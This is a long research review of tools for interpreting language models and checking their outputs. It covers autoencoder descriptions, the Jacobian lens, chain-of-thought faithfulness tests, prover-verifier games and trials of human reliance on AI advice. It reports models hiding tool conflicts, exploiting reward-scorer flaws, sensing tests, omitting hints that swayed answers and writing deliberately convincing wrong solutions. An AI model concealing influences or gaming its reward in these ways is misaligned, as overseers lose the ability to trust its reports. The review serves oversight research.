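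**h** → **h** + α‖**h**‖ × **Δ**/‖**Δ**‖

α sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly 50%. Even where the change removed "rabbit" completely, fewer than 80% of the lines ended in "mouse" or "house", and some were barely coherent. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on an older Claude model, with an autoencoder trained at a different layer.

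The descriptions have also helped developers fix a fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user's message reached the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed the drink to champagne. Across five such conversations, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to and rarely mentioned any other. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, and they then found training data that matched.

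In another case, the researchers asked the model for a calculation whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculating tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions of its internal activity suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The answer happened to be right, but an operator would naturally have assumed it came from the tool.

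Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a harder test. Researchers had trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, which led to odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent then had to find the motive behind the habits without access to the training data. It succeeded less than 3% of the time without the new tool and 12% to 15% of the time with it, so it still usually failed. The choice of layer also mattered, because autoencoders trained on a later layer described individual habits but not the flawed scoring behind them.

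### False claims and the limits of reconstruction

Some of the descriptions' claims are false. One description of the carrot rhyme quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another, of a passage on Korean history, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reading descriptions for their themes. They found that claims about the general subject were true more often than claims about details, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred across neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. All these checks covered claims about the text the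 model had read, which anyone can compare with the text. Developers and operators would most want to know what the model is doing with the text, but claims about that are much harder to check.

Šekrst and Geld argue that better reconstruction would not solve this problem. Successful reconstruction shows that a description identifies the activation, but not that it explains what the activation does. In their example, a description states that an activation occurs around words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of those words. If so, the claim about softening bad news does not improve the score, and replacing it with a false claim might not lower it. They interpret the deletion experiment in the same way. False claims related to the text helped the reconstructor more than unrelated ones, as one would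 expect if the score depended on closeness to the subject rather than truth.

The tool's developers had already conceded much of this. They treat its descriptions as hypotheses and checked each of their case studies by another method, such as searching the training data. Šekrst and Geld reply that auditors lack such checks where they most need them, because nobody has an independent record of a deployed model's hidden aims.

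The dispute is clearest over whether models detect that they are being tested. Anthropic reports that the descriptions showed signs of this on 26% of the problems in a standard programming test and in under 1% of real conversations. Making the test prompts more realistic generally lowered the measure or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside the model differs between tests and real use, but object that the model could be responding to artificial wording or formatting without believing it is being tested. Neither the comparison with real conversations nor the experiment with more realistic prompts rules that out.

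### The Jacobian lens

A simpler tool produces a ranked list of single words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, either immediately or later on. For each layer *l*, researchers compute

*J*ₗ = E[∂**h**(final, *t*′)/∂**h**(*l*, *t*)]

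The matrix *J*ₗ shows how much, on average, a small change to the activation at layer *l* and token *t* would change the final layer's activation at the same token or a later one, *t*′. The average is over token positions in a thousand prompts. The researchers multiply a new activation by *J*ₗ, then apply the step that the model normally uses to turn its final activation into a probability for each word.

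In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but as it counted, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. On other prompts, the lens has picked up a bug in code and planted instructions in search results, both of which an operator would want to be warned about.

The lens generates no text, so it should take much less compute to run than a verbalizer, and its output is quick to read. But the basic version covers only single-token words, and its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the network. A bare word can also be ambiguous. If "infection" came near the top of the list for a patient's notes, the nurse could not tell whether the network had registered an infection or ruled one out. Because *J*ₗ is an average over many prompts, it shows what an activation tends to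 do, which may not be what it did for this patient.

### Changing an internal state and watching the output

All these tools produce claims about what an activation represents. Researchers can test whether a claim is true of the model by intervention, changing the activation and running the rest of the network again. Suppose a description suggests that the hospital's model has linked a fever to an infection, and the model recommends antibiotics. A researcher can change the activation to represent a drug reaction instead of an infection, without changing the notes. If the description is faithful, the recommendation should change, perhaps to stopping the drug. If the recommendation stays the same, the description may still be correct about what the activation contains, but the model probably didn't base its recommendation on the infection.

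This is a stronger test than reconstruction because the result depends on the model under study, which was not used to write the description. It is the internal equivalent of rerunning the alarm with a lactate of 2.

Interventions are still easy to misread. Editing "rabbit" to "mouse" might have worked simply by making the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested a case where the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded, and added the resulting difference to the model's activation. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random change of the same kind did. Because the edit contained no instruction to write odd numbers, this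 is better evidence that the activation had carried information about the reward.

Even here, as Šekrst and Geld point out, the activation might represent a belief, an instruction or a mere tendency, and the edit could affect all three in the same way. The effect was also fragile, and the team could not reproduce it on the publicly available version of the model.

A negative result can also mislead, because a network can have several routes to the same answer. GPT-2 small, for example, still found the right name with fifteen relevant features switched off. A very large change may break the model, which would alter the answer whatever the activation had represented. Researchers therefore need to try changes of several strengths and compare each result with that of a random change.

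With attribution graphs, this work mainly takes people's time. Šekrst and Geld describe the effort as considerable for every prompt, in addition to the computing needed to train the substitute model, but they give no figure in hours. Natural language autoencoders make the intervention itself much easier, because a researcher can write it by editing a sentence. The experiment with rewards still used five descriptions for each edit and repeated the procedure ten times.

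Šekrst and Geld suggest automating the check. Software would edit a claim about what an activation does, test whether the rebuilt activation changed, and if so use the difference to steer the model. It would mark any claim that failed as unverified. This weakens their argument that no check is available for hidden aims. An intervention can show whether the activation that supposedly represents a secret goal affects what the model does, although it cannot prove that the model has that goal.

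### What an operator would still need

Tools that translate a network's internal activity into words are currently for researchers who audit models. Anthropic, for example, used natural language autoencoders to audit Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Auditors can spend days on a single puzzling answer, discarding most of the hypotheses they get from the tool and testing the rest. They also have access to the model's activations, which a hospital renting a language model over the internet would not normally have.

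The computing needed to train an autoencoder is becoming less of an obstacle for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Training one for a model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors, not counting the warm start, but the team has published trained autoencoders for several open models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that these also work on lightly retrained copies of the same models, with a noticeable loss of accuracy only for the largest. A hospital that had adapted an open model to its own records might therefore not need to train a new autoencoder. The same researchers also used the tool to describe the difference between a retrained model and the original. It identified the secret word in most of the models that had a hidden one, but was worse than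 the best existing methods at detecting models trained to give harmful advice.

The tool would be hard to use on a busy ward. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a 2,000-token set of notes would produce a million tokens. A single description could take the nurse more than a minute to read, and the original alarm's requirement allowed her two minutes for the whole decision. Somebody would have to choose in advance which few activations to read, and the results from the oracles and the auditing test show that a poor choice of layer can hide the answer.

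The nurse would also need to know how often such descriptions are wrong for patients like hers. A general warning to read them for themes is little help when she has to decide whether to call a doctor. The published tests measure whether a tool can recover secret words, hidden motives or facts about a text, not how many false alarms it would help a nurse catch.

The descriptions may also add little to the information the nurse already has. The network computes its activations from the notes, so the limit that Hullman and colleagues derived applies here, and an ideal nurse who had read the notes would learn nothing more about the patient from the descriptions. But a real nurse has not had time to read forty pages, and a reliable one-line pointer to the entry that mattered could help her a great deal.

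Automatic warnings are probably closer to practical use than descriptions, because software can monitor a few chosen features and alert the operator only when one crosses a threshold. Munigety calculated how much this might save a company that uses a language model to draft replies to customers. He assumed that 2% of drafts contain an error, that each missed error costs $50 and that each false warning costs $0.42. Under these assumptions, the best monitor reduced the expected cost per 1,000 drafts from $1,000 to about $9, but it only had to detect confused names in simple sentences. His method would also work on the ward, but the hospital would first have to measure how often its own model is wrong and how many of those errors the chosen features detect.

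## Getting answers and reasoning that a person can check

A nurse can read what a language model writes without access to its activations. Suppose a hospital's model writes that a patient's temperature has risen since noon, that her blood pressure has fallen, and that the two together suggest an infection, and then answers "call a doctor". If the nurse treats this text as a report of how the model reached its answer, the text has to be faithful. But she can use it to check the answer whether or not it is faithful, by looking up the two readings on the chart and deciding whether they justify calling a doctor.

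This text, like a message on the alarm's screen, can be legible without being faithful. If the model really answered "call a doctor" because a colleague's note contained the word "worried", the argument about temperature would be unfaithful, but the nurse could still check it and might be right to act on it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call legibility and faithfulness complementary, and hold that in high-stakes settings a correct answer matters more than understanding how the model produced it.

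### Testing whether a chain of thought is faithful

A language model's chain of thought is the text it writes to work through a problem before giving its answer. The model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the text can carry intermediate results forward, as a person's notes do in long division. But the model may also reach an answer early and then write a justification that played no part in producing it.

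Researchers usually test for this by planting a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) used "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by a letter.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the chain of thought in those cases mentions the hint.

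In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint in the prompt had influenced a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the same kind of test on 12 models with downloadable weights, with rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The average was 53.9% when the hint was an answer someone had suggested. That kind of hint matters on a hospital ward because patients' notes contain many of colleagues' opinions.

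Young also searched the texts for keywords that acknowledged the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an operator who sees only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgments. Small differences between models mean little, however, because the rates depend on how the cases are classified. In earlier work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

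The latest results depend heavily on how much work the hint requires. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions that each model could normally answer. A simple hint stated a wrong answer outright. A complex hint gave a rule, such as a piece of arithmetic, that the model had to work out to get the wrong answer. The measure was

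Δ = (share of questions where the model followed the hint without mentioning it) − (share where it chose that option with no hint)

If a model followed the hint without mentioning it on 30 questions in 100 and would have picked the same options on 4 anyway, Δ would be 0.26. For simple hints, Δ ranged from 0.03 to 0.38, and GPT-5.5 had the highest value. For complex hints, Δ was close to zero for most models, and GPT-5.5 fell to 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always mentioned them.

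These results fit an argument by Emmons and colleagues that a model can hide an influence only if it can act on that influence without written working. For the nurse, this suggests that a chain of thought is more likely to omit a colleague's one-line opinion than a long calculation. The experiment is not conclusive, since a model may ignore a complex hint simply because it can't work it out. Models also differ in what they can do without written working. Most needed it to multiply long numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 did nearly as well without it. A hospital would therefore have to repeat the test on its own model.

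A hospital could test whether a stray opinion sways the model by adding a line such as "The registrar thinks no action is needed" to the notes from past cases. It should count how often the answer changes as well as how often the model's written reasoning mentions the line, since a model that drops a correct warning because of a stray opinion is dangerous even if it always mentions the opinion. Dhoot and colleagues found that the models that followed hints most often were not the ones that concealed them most.

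*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. For example, the registrar's opinion might lead the model to look again at the blood tests, which might then decide the answer. The text would be incomplete, but the reasons it gave would be real. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect on its answer.

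A better test is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports an experiment on arithmetic problems that included hints. Researchers altered the hint in the question or in the chain of thought, and compared how much the answer changed in each case. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more often but rarely mentioned them. Four modified training methods made the model mention hints more often and made its answers depend more on the chain of thought.

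A model's activations may reveal some of what its written reasoning omits. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that classifiers reading a model's activations before it had written any reasoning predicted whether it would use a hint as well as a language model did after reading the whole chain of thought. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026). Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expects the difficulty to grow as models become more intelligent. Developers therefore also have good reason to aim for text that operators can check without trusting it as a report of the model's reasoning.

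### Prover-verifier games

Models do not automatically write text that people can check. When Kirchner and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. They then tried a prover-verifier game, in which a strong model, the prover, writes solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges them:

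1. Train the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions to problems with known answers, so that it learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. Tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Reward the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for *incorrect* solutions that it scores highly.
3. Add the prover's new solutions to the mixture, including the convincing wrong ones, and train a fresh verifier.
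4. Repeat for several rounds.

Let *V*′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch. The prover's reward was

- *V*′ if *V*′ is positive and the solution fits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
- −*V*′ if *V*′ is positive and the solution does not fit the role
- −1 if *V*′ is zero or negative

The helpful prover thus got no reward for a correct solution that the verifier scored as less convincing than average. The sneaky prover's role is to expose the verifier's weaknesses. If the verifier gave high scores to any neatly formatted solution, the sneaky prover would learn to write neatly formatted errors, and the next verifier would have to learn to use other features. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find errors that got past the verifier, and those errors became subtler.

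A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read.

The researchers recruited 75 raters to test whether solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. Raters had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. After excluding four raters who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments. The raters became slower and less accurate on solutions from the model trained only for correct answers. They became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, they could judge its solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written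 mathematics and got many more problems wrong.

This is direct evidence that the method can help people catch mistakes, though school mathematics is easy to standardise because it has known answers for training and a familiar style of solution. The raters also saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, whereas someone using a mostly accurate model sees few errors and may stop looking for them. The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. Raters seemed to find the later ones harder to judge, but only ten people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

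### The legibility tax

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Researchers call this loss of accuracy in exchange for clarity the legibility tax.

Whether a more legible model is worth the lost accuracy depends on how many errors readers catch. Suppose readers never reject a right solution, and they catch 80% of the legible model's wrong solutions but only 30% of the more accurate model's, because those are hard to read. On 100 problems, the accurate model makes 20 errors, of which readers catch 6 and miss 14. The legible model makes 40, of which they catch 32 and miss 8. The legible model therefore leaves 6 fewer undetected errors, but people have to redo 26 more problems. It is the better choice only if an undetected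 error is more than about four times as bad as having to redo a problem.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax arose partly because the prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. They suggested using one model to find the answer and another to write the justification. Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote each of the solver's solutions for a small verifier, with a penalty for changing the final answer. A sneaky translator wrote convincing solutions with wrong answers, as in the original game.

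The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same models reached only 22.3%. In this experiment, separating solving from translating therefore removed almost all of the loss in accuracy that comes from making solutions checkable. Kim and Lee acknowledge that part of the gap may have arisen because the prover in the ordinary game had no space for rough working before it wrote its solution. The models were also small and old, so the size of the loss in a current system is unknown.

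Kim and Lee report that the translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but they did not test human readers, so it is not known whether people would catch more errors in them. They call the translator "faithful", meaning only that it gives the same final answer as the solver. A translated solution is a new argument that a different model writes afterwards, so it is not evidence of how the solver reached the answer.

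When the solver is wrong, the translator still has to write an argument for the wrong answer. During training, the translator received a lower reward for making a wrong answer more convincing than average, but calculating that reward required the right answer, which nobody has in advance when the system is in use. A well-written argument for a wrong answer could then be harder to catch than the solver's original muddled reasoning. A trial with human readers would need to count the wrong answers they accept as well as the right ones they understand.

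### Questioning a model as an interactive proof

A nurse who has a finished answer in front of her can also question the model about it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when such questioning gives her good grounds for accepting the answer. In computer science, an interactive proof is an exchange in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. A good procedure has two properties:

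- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and the prover is honest, the verifier will probably accept it.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the verifier will probably not accept it, whatever the prover says.

The classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check perfectly. Zhang and his co-authors allow for a person who makes mistakes. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. In the worst case, every botched check lets the claim through, so a false claim passes with a probability of at most

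*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

Suppose a check done correctly exposes a false claim 75% of the time, and the nurse does it correctly 80% of the time. She then catches the false claim 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the time and misses it 40% of the time. If she makes three independent checks with these same odds, she misses it in all three 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time.

Repeated checks catch fewer errors if the same errors are hard for the person to spot each time. Suppose she has a 90% chance of catching half of all errors on any one check, but only a 30% chance of catching the other half, perhaps because they involve a drug she doesn't know. She catches 60% on average, but the chance that an error survives three checks is (0.1³ + 0.7³)/2, or about 17%, compared with 6.4% if every error were equally easy to catch. An error that survives the first check is more likely to be a difficult one, so her chance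 of catching it on the second check drops to 37.5%. In the extreme case, where she always catches 60% of errors and never catches the rest, repeating the check catches no more errors.

The mathematics in Zhang and colleagues requires the 60% to hold for every false claim and at every stage of the conversation, however the model has answered so far, so an average over many nurses and errors is not enough. It does not require the checks to be independent.

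Extra checks also make an operator more likely to reject a true claim. If the model always answers adequately and she does each check correctly 80% of the time, a true claim is guaranteed only a 51% chance (0.8³) of passing three checks. If the checks were simple enough to do correctly 98% of the time, three of them would limit false acceptances to about 2%, and she would still accept at least 94% of true claims. Making each check easier can therefore help more than adding checks.

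The paper's procedure starts with an evidence score of 1, multiplies it by 1/*q̄* after each passed check, and rejects the claim at the first failure. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, the person accepts only when the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20. Questions that only clarify the answer do not change the score. This procedure gives a better stopping rule than the one Weld proposed for interactive explanations, in which users ask for detail until they feel satisfied.

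The hard part is justifying the value of *q*. Random sampling can justify it for some claims. If a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, the organiser can list every requirement the schedule must meet, draw one at random, and compare it with the original records. A schedule that violates at least one of *J* requirements fails this check at least 1/*J* of the time, whatever answer the model gives. But with 100 requirements and a 90% chance of doing each comparison correctly, the organiser would need more than 300 passed checks to reach the 5% target, so having an ordinary program compare all 100 would be far easier.

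For the nurse's questions, there is usually no complete list to sample from. She can ask why the model suspects an infection and check the readings it cites, but she cannot easily estimate the chance that doing so would expose a wrong diagnosis. Breaking an argument into small steps does not guarantee a reliable verdict either. The paper cites experiments by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' verdicts on the steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

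Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a language model, rather than a person, questioned another model, without the prescribed checks or the evidence score. When the answering model was told to defend a wrong answer to a hard science question, the questioner accepted it in 6% to 9% of runs. On a more difficult exam, with the same pair of models and no such instructions, the questioner accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones. Acceptance after an exchange of plausible arguments was therefore no evidence that an answer was correct. A stronger pair accepted 37% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones on the same exam.

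### What a formal proof settles

A program can check some claims more reliably than any person or language model can. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a claim and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The program accepts or rejects the proof based only on its steps, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an opaque model wrote it.

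Under the hospital alarm's points list, a lactate of 4 or more gives the 3 points needed to sound the alarm. Suppose a developer wants to show that the alarm therefore sounds for every patient with a lactate that high. A formal proof would cover every possible breathing rate, while a test could try only some. If the proof assistant accepts the proof and works correctly, the developer needs no further evidence that the claim follows from the list's rules.

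She still has to check that the formal claim matches what she meant. Zhang and colleagues point out that a formal theorem may not match the original claim in ordinary language. She might have written the condition as "lactate above 4 *and* below 2" by mistake. No patient meets that condition, so any claim about the patients who meet it is trivially true, and the program would accept a proof of it. The formal rules might also differ from the software on the ward, or the laboratory might report lactate in different units.

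A formal proof can assure the nurse that the alarm follows its rule, but it does not show that a patient with a lactate of 4 needs a doctor. Someone with medical knowledge must judge whether the rule is a good one, using evidence about patients. Someone must also check that the formal claim matches the intended one, which is usually much less work than reading the whole proof.

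## Testing whether operators decide better

Operators may decide no better with an explanation than without it, even if the explanation is true of the system and easy to check. To test whether it helps, developers need a trial in which operators decide cases with known right answers.

Suppose the hospital wants to test the mark that flags an alarm resting on a doubtful reading. It takes the records of 100 past alarms, 70 true and 30 false, and divides its nurses into three groups at random. One group sees only the patients' charts and decides whether to call a doctor. Another group also sees the alarm, and the last group sees the alarm and the mark. Nobody has to test the alarm alone, because it would call a doctor every time. The results might look like this:

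| | Calls for the 70 patients who needed a doctor | No call for the 30 who did not | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 52 | 14 | 66 |
| Alarm alone | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Nurses with the alarm | 63 | 9 | 72 |
| Nurses with the alarm and the mark | 67 | 7 | 74 |
| Ideal user of the mark | 68 | 18 | 86 |

If nurses with the alarm had done worse than the alarm alone, the hospital would get better decisions by paging the doctor automatically. If they had done worse than nurses without the alarm, the hospital should switch it off. A person and a system achieve synergy when they do better together than either does alone. Here the alarm alone, with 70, did better than the nurses alone. Both groups of nurses who saw the alarm did slightly better still, so both achieved a little synergy.

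The hospital wanted the mark to help nurses catch false alarms, but they now catch 7 instead of 9, even though the average score rises from 72 to 74. The nurses also miss both of the hospital's targets, which were to dismiss at least 18 false alarms and no more than 2 true ones. A lack of information in the mark doesn't explain this, since an ideal user would have scored 86.

### Counting reliance on right and wrong advice

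A trial should report separately how often people follow advice that is right and advice that is wrong. If *p* is the share of alarms that are true, *a* the share of true alarms that nurses follow, and *b* the share of false alarms that they follow, then

share of right decisions = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

Without the mark, operators followed 63 of 70 true alarms (*a* = 90%) and 21 of 30 false ones (*b* = 70%). With the mark, *a* was 96% and *b* was 77%. The mark reduced under-reliance (rejecting right advice) but increased over-reliance (following wrong advice). Average accuracy rose only because true alarms outnumbered false ones. At a hospital where half the alarms were false, the same changes would have lowered it by about half a percentage point.

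A poster saying "Trust the alarm" could improve nurses' accuracy as much as the mark did, without giving them information about any patient. If the poster made nurses 5 percentage points more likely to follow any alarm, true or false, they would be right 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 74% of the time, the same as with the mark.

Whether the mark helps also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a patient is three times as bad as a wasted call, the nurses do better with the mark than without it, because it makes them act a little more like the alarm. They would do better still by following every alarm.

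### Choosing participants, cases and controls

Participants should be people who do the job. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong, and 20 of those studies used novices. Novices lack a nurse's medical knowledge, for example, so a trial with them could easily overstate how much nurses would defer to an alarm.

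In the trial, the system must also be wrong about as often as it is in real use. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that its pilot included only correct advice. Such a trial cannot detect over-reliance, because participants never receive wrong advice. Raising the error rate gives researchers more errors to study, but participants may become warier than they would be at work. The hospital should also include patients for whom the alarm did not sound, because nurses who depend on it may overlook the patients it misses.

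A trial must be large to detect a small difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 72% to 74%, the hospital would need about 7,700 decisions in each group, and more if each nurse makes many of them. Testing the mark on a few dozen alarms in one ward would provide almost no evidence about a two-point change.

Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people for an answer, showed them the advice, and then asked again. This lets researchers count how often people switch to correct advice and how often they switch to incorrect advice. But asking for an answer first can change behaviour, since people may defend an answer once they have given it. If nurses on the ward will see the alarm before they form an opinion, at least one group in the trial should also see the alarm first.

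A false explanation is also a useful control. Lai and Tan used one when they highlighted random words in reviews. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers shuffled the reasons given for an insulin dose without telling the doctors. The hospital could likewise put marks on 20 alarms chosen at random.

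### Why reported trust is not enough

Questionnaires are cheaper than trials, but an explanation can do well on them without improving any decision. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer, and 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

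Explaining AI advice to clinicians does not always make their decisions more accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a 2024 study, found that AI advice raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, but that adding explanations brought no significant further improvement.

Operators' opinions of explanations are sometimes informative. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which the clinicians who called the explanations helpful were generally the ones whose estimates improved. But the study had only ten participants, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted who would benefit. A hospital could use such ratings to choose which nurses to interview, but it would still need to measure how well they decide.

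### The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues

The broadest evidence on whether people and AI do better together comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the person alone, the system alone, and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, they kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 comparisons (effect sizes).

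The experiments used different scores, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each comparison to Hedges' *g*. This is the average score of the person and system together minus the average score of the baseline, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples. The person and system together did better than the person alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So the systems usually helped people, but leaving the decision to whichever was better alone would have worked better on average.

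That average covers very different results. When the person was better than the system, the combination beat both, with *g* = 0.46. When the system was better, the combination did worse than the system, with *g* = −0.54. One group of researchers had used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy on two tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
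| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. If it is true, it is discouraging for the hospital, because its nurses scored 66 alone, lower than the alarm's 70.

Synergy also depended on the kind of task. It was *g* = −0.27 for choosing among fixed options and 0.19 for creating something, such as a text or an image. The second figure was not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two was significant. Neither giving an explanation nor showing the system's confidence made a significant difference to synergy, and Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might put less effort into both.

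These results may not apply to a particular workplace. Researchers chose the tasks, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so the data include few other ways of dividing the work. The experiments also predate the language models now in use. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), Vaccaro advised organisations to check how well their systems are working, because many may be overestimating them.

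### Evidence that explanations persuade people

These results may occur because people treat any explanation as a reason to agree, regardless of its content. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people recruited online. Participants predicted either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only a prediction from GPT-4o, a language model. Others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

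None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, whether the prediction was right or wrong. In some groups, the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. The extremely persuasive style raised reliance less than the neutral one, perhaps because readers noticed that it was trying to persuade them. The breakdown by right and wrong predictions was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the accuracy result.

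People can find it reassuring when two sources of evidence agree, even if agreement doesn't make the advice more likely to be right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from a system that combined photographs and technical specifications. Half of them also saw what the system concluded from each source separately. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed.

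Participants followed the advice more often when they could see that the sources agreed, including when the advice was wrong, but seeing the sources disagree did not change their decisions. Written explanations also made people more willing to follow the advice in general, which improved accuracy because the advice was right three times out of four. The nurses might trust the system too much in the same way by assuming that every unmarked alarm is true, when 12 of the 80 are false.

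Many people may not read the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked participants to predict which university students would drop out. In one case, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants who had passed an ordinary attention test missed it. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice and explanation.

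The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with the answer everyone had already given and people had little reason to read on. People spent roughly twice as long when the AI disagreed with them. Even then, they switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. For people without experience of AI, text explanations were very persuasive but gave almost no help in telling right advice from wrong. With these explanations, they switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong.

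### Whether people had a chance to learn

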